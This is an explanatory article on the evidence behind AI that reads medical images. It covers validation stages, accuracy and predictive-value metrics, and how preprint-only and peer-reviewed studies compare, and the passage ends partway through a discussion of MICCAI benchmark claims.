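# Preprints, peer review and clinical validation in AI diagnosis from medical images

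## What kinds of evidence support an AI that reads medical images?

Artificial intelligence (AI) for medical imaging is software that analyses an image of a patient's body and returns a finding, such as likely pneumonia on a chest X-ray, a bleed on a head scan or diabetic damage in a photograph of the retina. It can read X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, digitised tissue slides, and ordinary photographs of the skin or the inside of the mouth. Hospitals mostly use it as decision support, so a clinician still makes the diagnosis.

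Researchers publish many accuracy figures for AI that reads medical images, but the tests behind them vary widely in rigor. One model may have been tested only on images from the hospital that supplied its training data, while another has been tested in a trial with real patients. Independent experts review some of these studies for a journal or conference before publication, while others go straight onto a public server. How demanding the test was (validation depth) is a separate question from whether experts have reviewed the study (publication status).

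### What the systems do and how developers build them

*A Clinical Primer on Computer Vision* (Parkinson and Lindner, 2026) describes three main tasks. Classification attaches a label, such as "osteoporosis", to an image or an object in it. Detection finds an object and draws a box around it. For example, software that looks for spinal fractures has to locate each vertebra before it can assess its shape. Segmentation traces an outline, which lets a doctor measure the volume of an organ or plan an operation. Products often use these tasks in sequence, so that a detector finds the hips on an X-ray and a classifier then sorts them into those with and without implants.

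In older systems, programmers wrote the rules by hand. A program might scan small patches of the image for an abrupt change in brightness, which marks an edge. Most developers now use labeled images to train a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The network outputs a score for each image, and a training procedure compares that score with the label and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, the values encode patterns that correlate with the labels. Developers don't choose these patterns, so they can't be sure in advance that the patterns are signs of disease.

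Teams usually take a network that has already learned to detect edges and textures from millions of everyday photographs and adjust it with a smaller set of medical images. This shortcut is called transfer learning. Developers extend the idea with foundation models, which they pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

The labels come from a reference standard, the method that researchers take as the truth, such as a biopsy or the consensus of several radiologists. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, prefer that term to the more common "ground truth" because medical labels may be uncertain. Experts looking at the same image do not always agree on the diagnosis.

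Before training, developers divide their images, for instance into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They use the tuning share to compare versions of the model and pick one. They don't use the test share until the end, because a network can fit its training images too closely (overfitting) and then do badly on new ones. Machine-learning papers often call the tuning share the "validation set", but a doctor may take "validated" to mean that the model has been proven to work. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing" instead. The older terms are still used, and Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, define internal validation as an independent check of the model already selected, not the process of selecting it.

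### Sensitivity, specificity and the rest

Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the model flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms, so a single pair of figures describes a product at only one threshold.

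Choosing the threshold for acting on a model's output is a medical decision. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Guidance often sets the threshold at 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer operated on. Clinicians from different countries gave acceptable thresholds from 5% to 40%.

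The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks cases no better than chance and 1 for a model that ranks every diseased case above every healthy one. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it does not depend on a decision threshold. Van Calster and colleagues note that if ADNEX divided all its probabilities by 100, its AUC would not change, but a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would fall below the threshold for major surgery. The division would ruin the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the disease is present. If a model is well calibrated, about twenty of every hundred patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. For this reason, among others, even a very high AUC does not prove that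 a model is useful.

A patient flagged by the model wants to know how likely the result is to be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It depends on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people tested. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of 90% when half of the people tested are ill, but about 8% when 1% are.

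| Per 10,000 people | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people | 5,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 500 | 10 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | about 8% |

The model is identical in both columns. At 1% prevalence there are 9,900 healthy people, and a tenth of them far outnumber nine-tenths of the hundred who are ill. In general, with prevalence *p*,

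PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

PPV rises quickly as the disease becomes more common. For a slightly more sensitive model (95%, with the same 90% specificity), *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices for scalable cardiovascular screening* gives a PPV below 10% at 1% prevalence, a third at 5% and half at 10%. A study on a collection rich in disease can therefore report a much higher PPV than the model would have in screening. In the data that Van Calster and colleagues used for ADNEX, for example, 49% of the tumours were malignant.

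In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing model, with its parameters and thresholds locked, at community screening sessions in eastern Taiwan. Trained non-specialists photographed the mouths of 602 people with handheld devices. For the highest-risk category of lesion, the AUC was 0.957 and the specificity 98.6%, but specialists confirmed only 12 of the 68 lesions that the system flagged as high-risk, a PPV of 17.6%. The PPV was low despite the high specificity because only 16 of the 4,000 lesions in the analysis were high-risk. For the same reason, a program that never flagged anything would have had an overall accuracy of 99.6%, higher than the system's 98.5%.

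The tool still has some value, because it found 12 of the 16 dangerous lesions. Whether that justifies 68 referrals depends on how burdensome a referral is and how harmful a missed cancer is. Liu and colleagues suggest a modest role for the software, helping to decide which patients specialists see first.

### Validation depth

**Internal validation** tests a model on data from the same source as its training data. Developers either hold back a random share or use cross-validation, which rotates the held-back share until every image has been used for testing. This shows only whether the model works on new patients from the same place, and only if no patient's scans appear in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, the model can score well by recognizing the patient, so *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging* makes "patient-disjoint" testing the minimum requirement. *Radiomics in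 spinal research*, a review of models that use measurements from spinal images, treats a model with only internal results as a hypothesis, not a tool ready for the clinic.

**External validation** tests an unchanged model on patients from a different hospital, population or source to see whether its performance holds up, since scanners, imaging protocols and patients differ between hospitals. *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management* distinguishes between temporal validation, on patients from a later period, and geographic validation, at independent centres or in other countries. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found studies that took their external data from another public benchmark, for example by training on the 2020 edition of a collection and testing on the 2021 edition. It ranks these below tests on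 patients from independent hospitals. This ranking is right because public benchmark data have already been selected and cleaned.

Neither test involves a clinician. In a **reader study**, doctors interpret the same cases with and without the model's output, and researchers compare the decisions to see whether the software helps. Accurate software does not necessarily improve doctors' decisions, because a doctor may dismiss a correct alarm or trust a wrong one. Such studies can be scarce. *Graph and Geometric Deep Learning for Intracranial Aneurysm Geometry and Hemodynamics* placed twelve studies on a ladder of evidence, and one had reached a formal reader study. Reader studies mostly use old cases, though, and the doctors' answers do not affect anyone's treatment.

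A **silent trial**, or shadow evaluation, tests a model on current patients without affecting their care. The hospital connects the model to its working systems and runs it on new images as they arrive, but clinicians do not see the output. This shows how well the model performs on the images that the hospital's own scanners produce. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a trial in Britain's National Health Service, in which staff reviewed the hidden outputs afterwards and used the findings to configure the system and prepare its safety documents. A silent trial can also expose serious practical faults. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which concerns drug choice but sets out a similar sequence of tests, lists slow responses, missing data and types of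 patients that the model cannot handle. Hospitals run these trials in widely varying ways and have no clear guidelines to follow, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

**Early clinical use** lets clinicians see the output and act on it, on a small scale. *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* lists its aims as measuring real clinical performance, checking safety, studying how people work with the system and preparing larger trials. The Taiwanese screening study roughly fits this stage, but its reference standard had weaknesses. The three specialists who supplied it could see the model's classifications as they judged the photographs, and they worked without routine biopsies. The model may have influenced some of their judgments that agreed with it.

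A **randomised trial** assigns patients by chance to care with or without the software to test whether it improves care. Chance assignment keeps healthier patients from being concentrated in one group. Improvement can be measured in several ways. For example, the MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography, which *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* cites, looked at the cancers found and the workload of the people reading the screens.

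The strength of the evidence varies widely between products. Among devices that analyse images of the eye, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomised trial for LumineticsCore, a silent prospective study for SELENA+ and only retrospective studies, which use images collected earlier, for MONA DR. Evidence that such AI benefits patients is even scarcer. In *Bridging Diagnostic Accuracy and Patient Outcomes in Medical Imaging AI*, Bahmane (2026) gathered ten imaging studies that reported real-world results as well as accuracy, and found a measurable effect on patients in three.

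### Preprints, conferences and journals

Bahmane's review is a preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review. Its web page carries a warning that such papers should not guide clinical practice.

Preprint servers screen papers but do not peer review them. medRxiv, a server for health research, checks submissions for plagiarism, unscientific content and material that could endanger patients or the public. It also checks for ethical oversight and trial registration, and for details that could identify a patient. Screening usually takes two to four days. It does not establish whether the test images were independent of the training images, or whether the conclusion follows from the results. Authors can post revisions until a journal accepts the paper. Earlier versions stay online, as do withdrawn preprints, which carry a watermark.

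Much imaging work comes from computer scientists, who tend to post preprints on arXiv, a server for physics, mathematics and computing. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission fits the subject and meets basic scholarly standards. The Decoder reports that arXiv lacks the means for in-depth quality checks and now relies on outside peer review to filter review articles in computer science. Text from language models has added to the screening workload. infoDOCKET's *AI Content Is Tainting Preprints* (2025) cites an estimate that arXiv rejects roughly 2% of submissions as products of AI, paper mills or both, and reports that medRxiv and its sister server bioRxiv turn away more than ten formulaic manuscripts a day. CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv has since threatened to suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. *Systematic examination of preprint platforms*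 surveyed 44 servers in 2020 and found that only three checked for unfounded medical claims.

In peer review, independent experts assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. At a journal, an editor consults several referees, who look for weaknesses in the assumptions, methods and conclusions. The authors answer the referees and revise the manuscript, sometimes more than once, and the editor typically publishes it only when satisfied with the replies.

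Computer scientists publish much of their leading work at conferences rather than in journals, and medical imaging has its own conferences, such as MICCAI. A programme committee collects all submissions at one deadline, assigns each to several reviewers, often allows the authors one short reply, and then accepts or rejects on a fixed date. This schedule makes review fast, but it leaves reviewers little room to demand new experiments, such as a test at a second hospital, which can take months to arrange.

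Peer reviewers can ask for a harder test, but a paper can be accepted without one. Preprints and peer-reviewed papers can therefore each have either limited or extensive validation.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| **Preprint only** | A posted manuscript that reports an AUC on held-out images from the developers' own hospital | A registered randomised trial whose authors post the results before any journal has reviewed them |
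| **Reviewed** | A journal article on a brain-bleed detector that has met only scans from its home centre | A journal article on a randomised trial of AI-supported screening |

Acceptance by a journal moves a study down a row overnight. Only another test moves the model across a column.

medRxiv posts trial results as long as the authors supply a registration number and ethics approval, so a strong trial can appear there with the same unreviewed status as a small pilot. Weak studies are also common in journals. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 29 studies of research algorithms that look for bleeding on head CT. Many drew their scans from a single centre and stopped at internal validation. One entry lists a sample size of five and a sensitivity of 0.92. Five patients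 cannot yield that figure, so either the sensitivity was calculated over scan slices instead of patients, or the table contains an error.

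## How many diagnostic claims exist only as preprints?

No group appears to have counted preprint-only studies across the whole field. That would mean listing every study that tests AI on diagnostic images, in journals, conference proceedings and several preprint servers, then checking whether each preprint has since gained a reviewed version. Several groups have counted part of the field, but their percentages differ widely, partly because they counted different kinds of paper at different times. The most recent of these counts found that 220 of 705 studies (31.2%) existed only as preprints.

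### The count from August 2026

That count comes from *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers adapt foundation models to medical images. The review excludes studies that used a foundation model exactly as supplied. It also excludes ordinary networks pretrained on everyday photographs, so the count does not cover most older imaging AI. Of the 705 studies, 356 evaluated classification or diagnosis. Many of the rest traced the outlines of organs or tumours, which is not a diagnostic claim in the strict sense.

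On 1 August 2026 the team searched PubMed, Scopus, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore (an engineering library that holds many conference papers) and arXiv for English-language reports dated from January 2020 onwards. The searches returned 4,975 records, including 1,075 from arXiv. After removing duplicates and adding 91 records found by following citations and checking proceedings, the team had 2,755 to screen. Screening left 1,096 reports to read in full. The team obtained 790 of these and rejected 71. The remaining 719 reports described 705 separate studies.

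Of the 705 studies, 220 existed only as preprints. The other 485 counted as formally published because they had appeared in a journal, conference proceedings or a book by the date of the search. These counts don't reflect how closely referees examined the work. They also depend on matching preprints to their published versions, which the reviewers did by comparing models, patient groups, authors and outcomes.

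The 306 reports that the reviewers could not obtain are a larger worry, because they amount to 27.9% of those sought. If these had qualified at the same 91% rate as the reports the reviewers did read, they would have added about 270 studies. The preprint share would have dropped to about 22% if all of these were formal publications, and risen to about 50% if all were preprints. The missing reports seem more likely to have lowered the share, since anyone can download a preprint from arXiv while many journal articles require a subscription. However, the reviewers did not query medRxiv directly, so they could easily have missed studies posted only there, which would have raised it.

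The review also allows a direct comparison of publication status with validation depth. It covers the 473 studies that made a controlled comparison, such as testing the same pretrained model with and without a particular change. Of these, 322 had reached formal publication and 151 were preprint-only. (The review contains another group of 220 studies, those that lacked such a comparison. It is a different set from the 220 preprints.)

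| | Formally published | Preprint-only |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with a controlled comparison | 322 | 151 |
| Externally validated | 97 (30.1%) | 41 (27.2%) |
| External validation unclear | 5 | 1 |

The difference is about three percentage points. For samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 points in favour of the preprints to 12 points in favour of the published papers, so the data are consistent with a modest advantage for either group or none. Phuntsho and colleagues draw no conclusion from the gap. Within this corpus, readers can therefore infer very little about a model's external testing from a paper's acceptance by a journal or conference.

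That does not show that review makes no difference. Many of the preprints were probably under review at the time of the search, so the two groups partly contain the same kind of paper at different stages. Some published papers may have added their external test because a referee asked for it. The comparison also covers only one feature of a study, and others were rare throughout. Only 10 of the 705 studies reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty, and none met the reviewers' criteria for strong evidence. The three reviewers devised the grading scheme themselves and divided the reports among them, without a second person checking every decision.

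### The count from the pandemic

*On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* (Born, Beymer and colleagues, 2021) is a manual review of 463 papers from 2020 that applied AI to lung images of COVID-19 patients, found by searching PubMed, arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv. Preprints made up 69% of the papers in the first quarter and 45% in the last. With only four quarters to compare, the decline was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

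Researchers in imaging AI were already posting preprints before the pandemic. Born and colleagues also ran keyword counts for 2017 to 2019 and found 29 preprints for every 100 PubMed-indexed papers on AI for breast imaging, and 37 for every 100 on AI for chest imaging. For COVID-19 the ratio rose to 58 per 100, which means preprints made up about 37% of all papers. These ratios come from automatic searches rather than the 463 papers that the team read, so they can't be compared directly with the figures from those papers.

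The team then graded the papers for maturity, scoring each from 0 to 1 in five categories and sorting the totals into low, medium and high. Almost 70% of the papers were rated low. Twelve were rated high, or 2.7% of the 437 papers left after the team excluded review articles. Papers on CT scored higher on average than papers on chest X-rays (2.1 against 1.3), and a larger share of them were peer-reviewed (57% against 43%). This is weak evidence that peer review and quality go together. The X-ray papers also focused heavily on diagnosing COVID-19, and papers on that task scored poorly.

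Citation rates were also a poor guide to a paper's maturity. Across the whole set, a paper's age predicted its citation rate better than its maturity did (correlations of 0.35 and 0.12), although highly mature papers received more citations per month than the least mature (6.9 against 1.9). Papers that appeared early in the pandemic kept collecting citations regardless of their quality, and posting a preprint is the quickest way to appear early.

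### Why the date of a count matters

A study posted last month has had no chance to pass review, yet it correctly counts as "preprint-only" alongside a manuscript that three journals rejected. The percentage therefore depends heavily on the mix of new and old papers, and in a growing field most papers are new.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. In each of two fields, half of the current year's studies are still preprint-only, along with 20% of last year's and 15% of all older ones. One field produces 100 studies every year, and the other doubles its output each year.

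| Year of study | Still preprint-only | Steady field: studies | Steady field: preprint-only | Doubling field: studies | Doubling field: preprint-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15% | 100 | 15 | 100 | 15 |
| 2024 | 15% | 100 | 15 | 200 | 30 |
| 2025 | 20% | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| 2026 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 800 | 400 |
| **Total** | | **400** | **100 (25%)** | **1,500** | **525 (35%)** |

Authors and journals behave identically in both fields, and in both of them 15% of studies stay unreviewed for good. Yet the count gives 25% for one and 35% for the other. In general, if *n*ₐ is the number of studies of age *a* and *u*ₐ is the share of them that still lack a reviewed version, then

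preprint-only share = Σ *n*ₐ*u*ₐ / Σ *n*ₐ.

Because *u*ₐ falls with age, growth gives the most weight to the years in which it is highest.

Most of the 705 studies are recent. Phuntsho and colleagues found none from 2020 to 2022, 26 from 2023, 130 from 2024, 261 from 2025 and 288 (40.9% of the total) from the first seven months of 2026. With the hypothetical percentages from the table, this mix of years would give about 220 preprint-only studies, matching the review's count. The match is no evidence for those percentages, because a flat 31.2% in every year would give the same total. If the table's percentages are right, about one such study in seven never gets reviewed, compared with nearly one in three if the share is the same every year. A total from a single day cannot distinguish these two cases, but the review's supplementary files record each study's publication status, so anyone could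 calculate the share for each year.

*The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* reports that by the end of October 2020, journals had published more than 40% of the COVID-19 preprints from that January, but less than 10% of those from August or later. This publication lag may also explain the fall in the preprint share that Born and colleagues saw during 2020. In the first quarter, the subject was only weeks old, so hardly any papers on it could have got through a journal's review process. By the autumn, journals were publishing work from the spring, which would have lowered the preprint share even if researchers posted preprints as readily as before.

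Publication lag may also make the early peer-reviewed literature on a new tool lean towards positive results. *AJR: Positive studies may get published faster*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, summarises an analysis of 516 imaging studies by Treanor and colleagues. Studies with positive conclusions moved from completion to publication faster than those with negative ones.

The choice of database matters as much as the date. *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology*, a scoping review (a survey meant to map a subject), searched Scopus, PubMed and IEEE Xplore. It excluded grey literature, meaning work outside the usual publishing channels, and ended with 67 studies. Those studies can't be used to estimate the preprint share of radiology research, because the search was designed to exclude preprints. Reviewers who include preprints have trouble keeping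 up with them. *Medical Segment Anything Model (MedSAM)*, a review of one family of image-outlining tools, includes a minority of preprints, treats their conclusions as provisional and warns that some recent ones may be missing.

Conference papers complicate the count, because "paper" means different things in computer science and medicine. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) reports that MICCAI received over 2,300 submissions in 2023 and accepted 730. Those are full papers, and for many of them the proceedings are the final version. A "paper" at a radiology congress is usually a talk with a short abstract. *Characteristics and trends in publication of scientific papers*, a study of the European Congress of Radiology, notes that fewer than half of the papers presented at medical conferences are later published as full articles. Phuntsho and colleagues count conference publication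 as formal publication. A clinician who trusts only journals would count a larger share as unreviewed, by an amount that depends on how many of the 485 published studies appeared only at conferences.

### How many preprints are reviewed in the end

No study seems to have tracked how many radiology or medical-imaging preprints later gain a peer-reviewed version. The closest evidence comes from neighbouring fields, where estimates vary widely.

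*How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) found that peer-reviewed venues eventually published about 77% of arXiv's computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017, 65.7% under the same title and 11.4% under a changed one. A search by title alone would have missed roughly one in seven of the published papers, so some manuscripts that other counts list as preprint-only may have a reviewed version under a new name. The unpublished preprints include some that reviewers rejected and a few that their authors never meant for a journal.

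Across all subjects the figure is lower. *Is preprint the future of science?* (2021) matched 2.8 million preprints against a large bibliographic database and found published versions for 41%. The proportion was 69% in physics, 51% in mathematics and less than 10% in some economics collections, so the average depends heavily on which servers are included.

Estimates of the share of medical preprints that reach a journal range from about half to three-quarters. Among 3,343 COVID-19 preprints posted on medRxiv in 2020, *Evaluation of Publication of COVID-19–Related Articles Initially Presented as Preprints* found 51.2% in journals by March 2022 and 52.1% by that October. Only 30 more papers appeared in those seven months, so lag cannot fully explain why nearly half had no journal version after about two years. Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported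 in medRxiv Preprints*, found that 77% of one month's medRxiv preprints reached a journal within two years. The US National Institutes of Health ran a pilot that added preprints to PubMed, and *Phase 1 of the National Institutes of Health Preprint Pilot* found that about 72% of them, or 2,512, reached a journal.

Diagnostic preprints seem to reach journals less often than average. Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues (2023), in *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research*, followed 329 medRxiv preprints from the first nine months of 2020 for twelve months each. They used medRxiv's links to journal versions, searched Google and Google Scholar, and wrote to authors. Within twelve months, journals had published 48.9% of all the preprints, 32 of the 100 diagnostic studies, and 58 of the 152 screening studies (38.2%). The median time to publication was 5.3 months overall and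 more than six months for diagnostic studies. These figures are the nearest stand-in for data on imaging AI, but an imperfect one. Nearly three-quarters of the 329 preprints concerned COVID-19, the diagnostic studies were not specifically about images, and twelve months is a short time for a paper that may have to be submitted to several journals.

Sommer and colleagues asked researchers why their preprints, 152 in all, had not been published in a journal. Only 12 gave a usable answer. Seven said at least one journal had rejected the paper, three blamed lack of time, one felt the preprint had already received attention, and one had never planned to submit it. Journals' stated grounds for rejection included lack of novelty and a poor fit with the journal, neither of which means the findings were wrong. With so few replies, the survey is more useful for listing possible reasons than for estimating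 how common each one is.

Some reported publication rates are very low. *COVID-19-Related manuscripts* found a journal version for 20% of 39,243 preprints from 2020 and 2021, and *Reproducibility of COVID-19 pre-prints* found 17% for arXiv, 30% for bioRxiv and 32% for medRxiv. These figures don't measure the proportion that eventually gets published, because many of the papers were recent when the researchers checked, and databases of biomedical journals may not register a conference version of an arXiv paper.

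### The case for posting before review

Researchers post preprints mainly for speed. In the NIH pilot, an average of 100 days passed between preprint and journal article in the first year, and 162 days in the second. During those months, the preprint is the only way for other researchers to see the work, copy the method or test it on their own patients.

Supporters also hope for open comment, in which any reader, not just two or three referees, can point out a mistake. *Motivations, concerns and selection biases when posting preprints* describes earlier interviews with 38 people involved in preprints, including funders and the staff of preprint services. More than 20 named rapid dissemination and the chance of feedback as benefits, but more than 20 also complained that readers make little use of the commenting tools. Comment counts support this complaint. *Assessment of Concordance and Discordance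 Among Clinical Studies Posted as Preprints* looked at 47 medRxiv preprints that later appeared in high-impact journals and so were likely to attract attention. The median preprint had about 4,000 views and no comments. Readers may write to the authors privately or argue on social media, but later readers can't tell this from the preprint page. Without comment, rapid posting also has a drawback, and *The use and acceptability of preprints in health and social care settings* lists the usual complaint that the growing number of papers of mixed quality makes reliable evidence slower to find.

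The third argument has grown stronger with commercial AI models, which companies replace every few months. A team may test a chatbot on X-rays, spend a year in review and publish a result about a product that few people still use. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) collected 40 studies of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and calculated how old the newest model in each study was when it came out.

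| Type of publication | Studies | Median age of newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprint | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| **All** | **40** | **281 days** |

In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer had already released a successor to at least one of the models tested. Only three studies clearly reran any of their tests on a newer model.

The gap between journals and preprints is large, but the sample cannot be used to estimate a general rate. Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide range of tasks, coded them alone and used a chatbot, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, throughout. He says the counts describe only these 40 papers. Posting a study early as a preprint also does not guarantee that its models are current. In three preprints in the collection, all posted on 15 July 2026, the newest model was between 455 and 722 days old.

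Faster publication would solve only part of the problem, because many researchers test models that are already old. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate large language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. They compared the models in each paper with the strongest one available at the time of testing, using an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's model trailed by 10.45 points, somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was widening by about 4 points a year. Most papers do not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did state one, the median gap was 3.52 points. Both figures show a gap, but its size is uncertain.

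The argument that review delays make results obsolete applies most to studies that test general-purpose commercial models on scans. Even for these studies, Iacono separates claims that expire quickly, such as an accuracy score or a ranking, from findings that may last longer, such as how doctors respond to a chatbot's advice. A classifier that a hospital team trained itself stays the same until someone changes it, so a year in review does not make its test results obsolete, although scanners and patients may change in the meantime.

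He suggests that researchers post dated scores as a preprint, which they can update, and send the more durable conclusions to a journal. If a newer model came out during review, they would test it on a small set of cases chosen in advance, including the hardest cases and those where an error would be most dangerous, and publish the outcome beside the original result. He has not yet tested whether this small rerun predicts the results of a full one.

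## What does peer review improve, and what does it miss?

Reviewed papers on imaging AI disclose more about their methods than preprints do, but there is much less evidence that their findings are more often right. Referees mostly don't see the images, labels or code behind a manuscript. Journals and conferences have accepted papers whose claimed improvements could easily be due to chance, and dozens that relied on photographs nobody had checked.

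### How much the papers disclose

Sivanesan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Reporting Adherence*, compared reviewed and unreviewed papers. They searched two databases of medical journals and three preprint servers for diagnostic accuracy studies that appeared between the release of the CLAIM checklist and June 2021. From these they took the 100 with the highest Altmetric scores, which measure online attention, including news and social media. They checked each paper against CLAIM's 42 items. The median journal paper reported 24 items (57%) and the median preprint reported 16 (38%, though the team reports 40%).

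A point on the CLAIM checklist shows only that a paper reports an item. A team that trained and tested its model on one hospital's scans can earn the points for describing its data by stating this clearly, but that doesn't make the test more demanding. The score is still useful because readers can't judge a design that the paper doesn't describe. Even the reviewed papers left out about two in five items.

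Peer review may explain little of the gap. Sivanesan and colleagues compared different papers, not the same papers before and after review, and journals tend to accept manuscripts that were already well written. Authors who aim for a demanding journal may also fill in the checklist before they submit. Subject matter could explain part of the gap too. Papers on COVID-19 reported less than the others (43% against 54%). If they made up a larger share of the preprints than of the journal papers, as seems likely for 2020 and 2021, the preprints would have scored lower for that reason alone.

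Choosing papers by attention limits the inference further. Within the sample, papers with more complete reporting drew more attention. That correlation (0.68) was stronger than the one between completeness and the journal's impact factor (0.43). If the pattern holds more widely, the 100 papers were better reported than most, and reporting in ordinary papers is even less complete. But some of the correlation may reflect the difference between journals and preprints, because journal articles usually attract more attention. Among the medRxiv studies that Janda and colleagues followed, the median Altmetric score was 3 for the preprint and 7 for the resulting article.

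### What changes between the preprint and the article

Comparing two versions of the same paper avoids some of these problems. medRxiv posted 1,399 new preprints in September 2020, and journals had published 1,077 of them two years later. Janda and colleagues examined the 547 of these that were clinical trials, observational studies or meta-analyses with health outcomes. They compared the sample size, main outcome (the "primary end point"), numerical result and conclusion in the preprint and journal versions, and counted a sample size or result as matching only if the numbers were identical. They also split the pairs by the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles.

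| What matched | All pairs | Journals with impact factor 10 or more | Journals with impact factor under 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 86.4% | 75.7% | 88.2% |
| Primary end point | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Numerical result | 81.1% | 66.0% | 84.2% |
| Conclusion | 96.2% | 93.3% | 96.5% |

Few of the changes mattered much. Results differed in 101 pairs. The effect kept the same direction and statistical significance in 66 of these, and at least one of the two changed in only five. Results most often differed because the sample size had changed, and the journal version usually had the larger sample. Conclusions differed in 21 pairs.

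Articles in the more prominent journals had more results that differed from their preprints. Referees at these journals may have asked for more changes, or the researchers may have kept recruiting patients during review. Sample sizes differed between preprint and article in 25 pairs from these journals, and the article had the larger sample in 18 of them.

Janda and colleagues could have missed some of the referees' influence because they compared each article with the latest preprint version posted before acceptance, which might already contain changes a referee had requested. When they repeated the analysis with the first posted versions, they found similar rates, though only 87 of the 547 preprints had more than one version.

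These comparisons leave out the 322 preprints that had no journal version, so high agreement between preprints and published papers doesn't show whether review helped. Suppose referees reject 23 of 100 manuscripts and pass the other 77 unchanged. Every published pair would match perfectly whether the referees had rejected the 23 worst manuscripts, which would do a great deal of good, or 23 at random, which would do none. Janda and colleagues suggest that editors and referees may act mainly as gatekeepers, but they don't know how many of the 322 preprints a journal had rejected and how many the authors never submitted.

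Some evidence supports the gatekeeper explanation. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 preprints and found that trials with few patients or a high risk of bias were less likely to reach a journal. An earlier, smaller review had not found this, perhaps because it included too few trials to detect it. The pattern is less clear for diagnostic tests. *An evaluation of the preprints*, a study of papers from the 2022 mpox emergency, used QUADAS-2, a standard set of questions for judging bias in diagnostic studies, to grade five diagnostic preprints that reached a journal and five that didn't. It found no consistent difference in quality between the groups, but ten papers are too few to settle the question. Ratings for three of the five published papers changed on at least one question, and in one of them the risk of bias from patient selection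 went from "unclear" to "low". That may be the most typical benefit of review, since a referee who asks how patients were selected can get a clear answer into print.

*Assessment of Concordance and Discordance Among Clinical Studies Posted as Preprints* compared 47 preprints with their published versions in high-impact journals. Disclosure also improved in this sample. In eight pairs, only the journal version had a conflict-of-interest statement. Conclusions matched in 45 of the 46 pairs that stated them clearly. The researchers say this sample may show preprints at their best. Three of them also worked with Janda on the larger comparison, in which one declared that he had co-founded medRxiv and another that he was affiliated with it. Both comparisons use public documents, so anyone can check them.

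These results are only a rough guide for imaging AI. Janda and colleagues excluded modelling studies and a mixed category of "other" designs, which together made up 48% of the month's preprints, and a paper describing a new image classifier could have fallen into either group. Agreement between versions also doesn't make a result correct. If a patient's scans had leaked from the training set into the test set, the same inflated accuracy would appear in both versions.

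### Claims that a new model beats the old one

Many computer scientists publish an imaging method by showing that it scores higher than earlier ones. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, posted as a preprint in May 2025, examines how well supported such claims are in 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. More than 80% of the papers printed the best method's score in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a test of statistical significance.

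The median gap between the best method and the runner-up was only 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy for the classifiers. Among papers with a test set, the median size was 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

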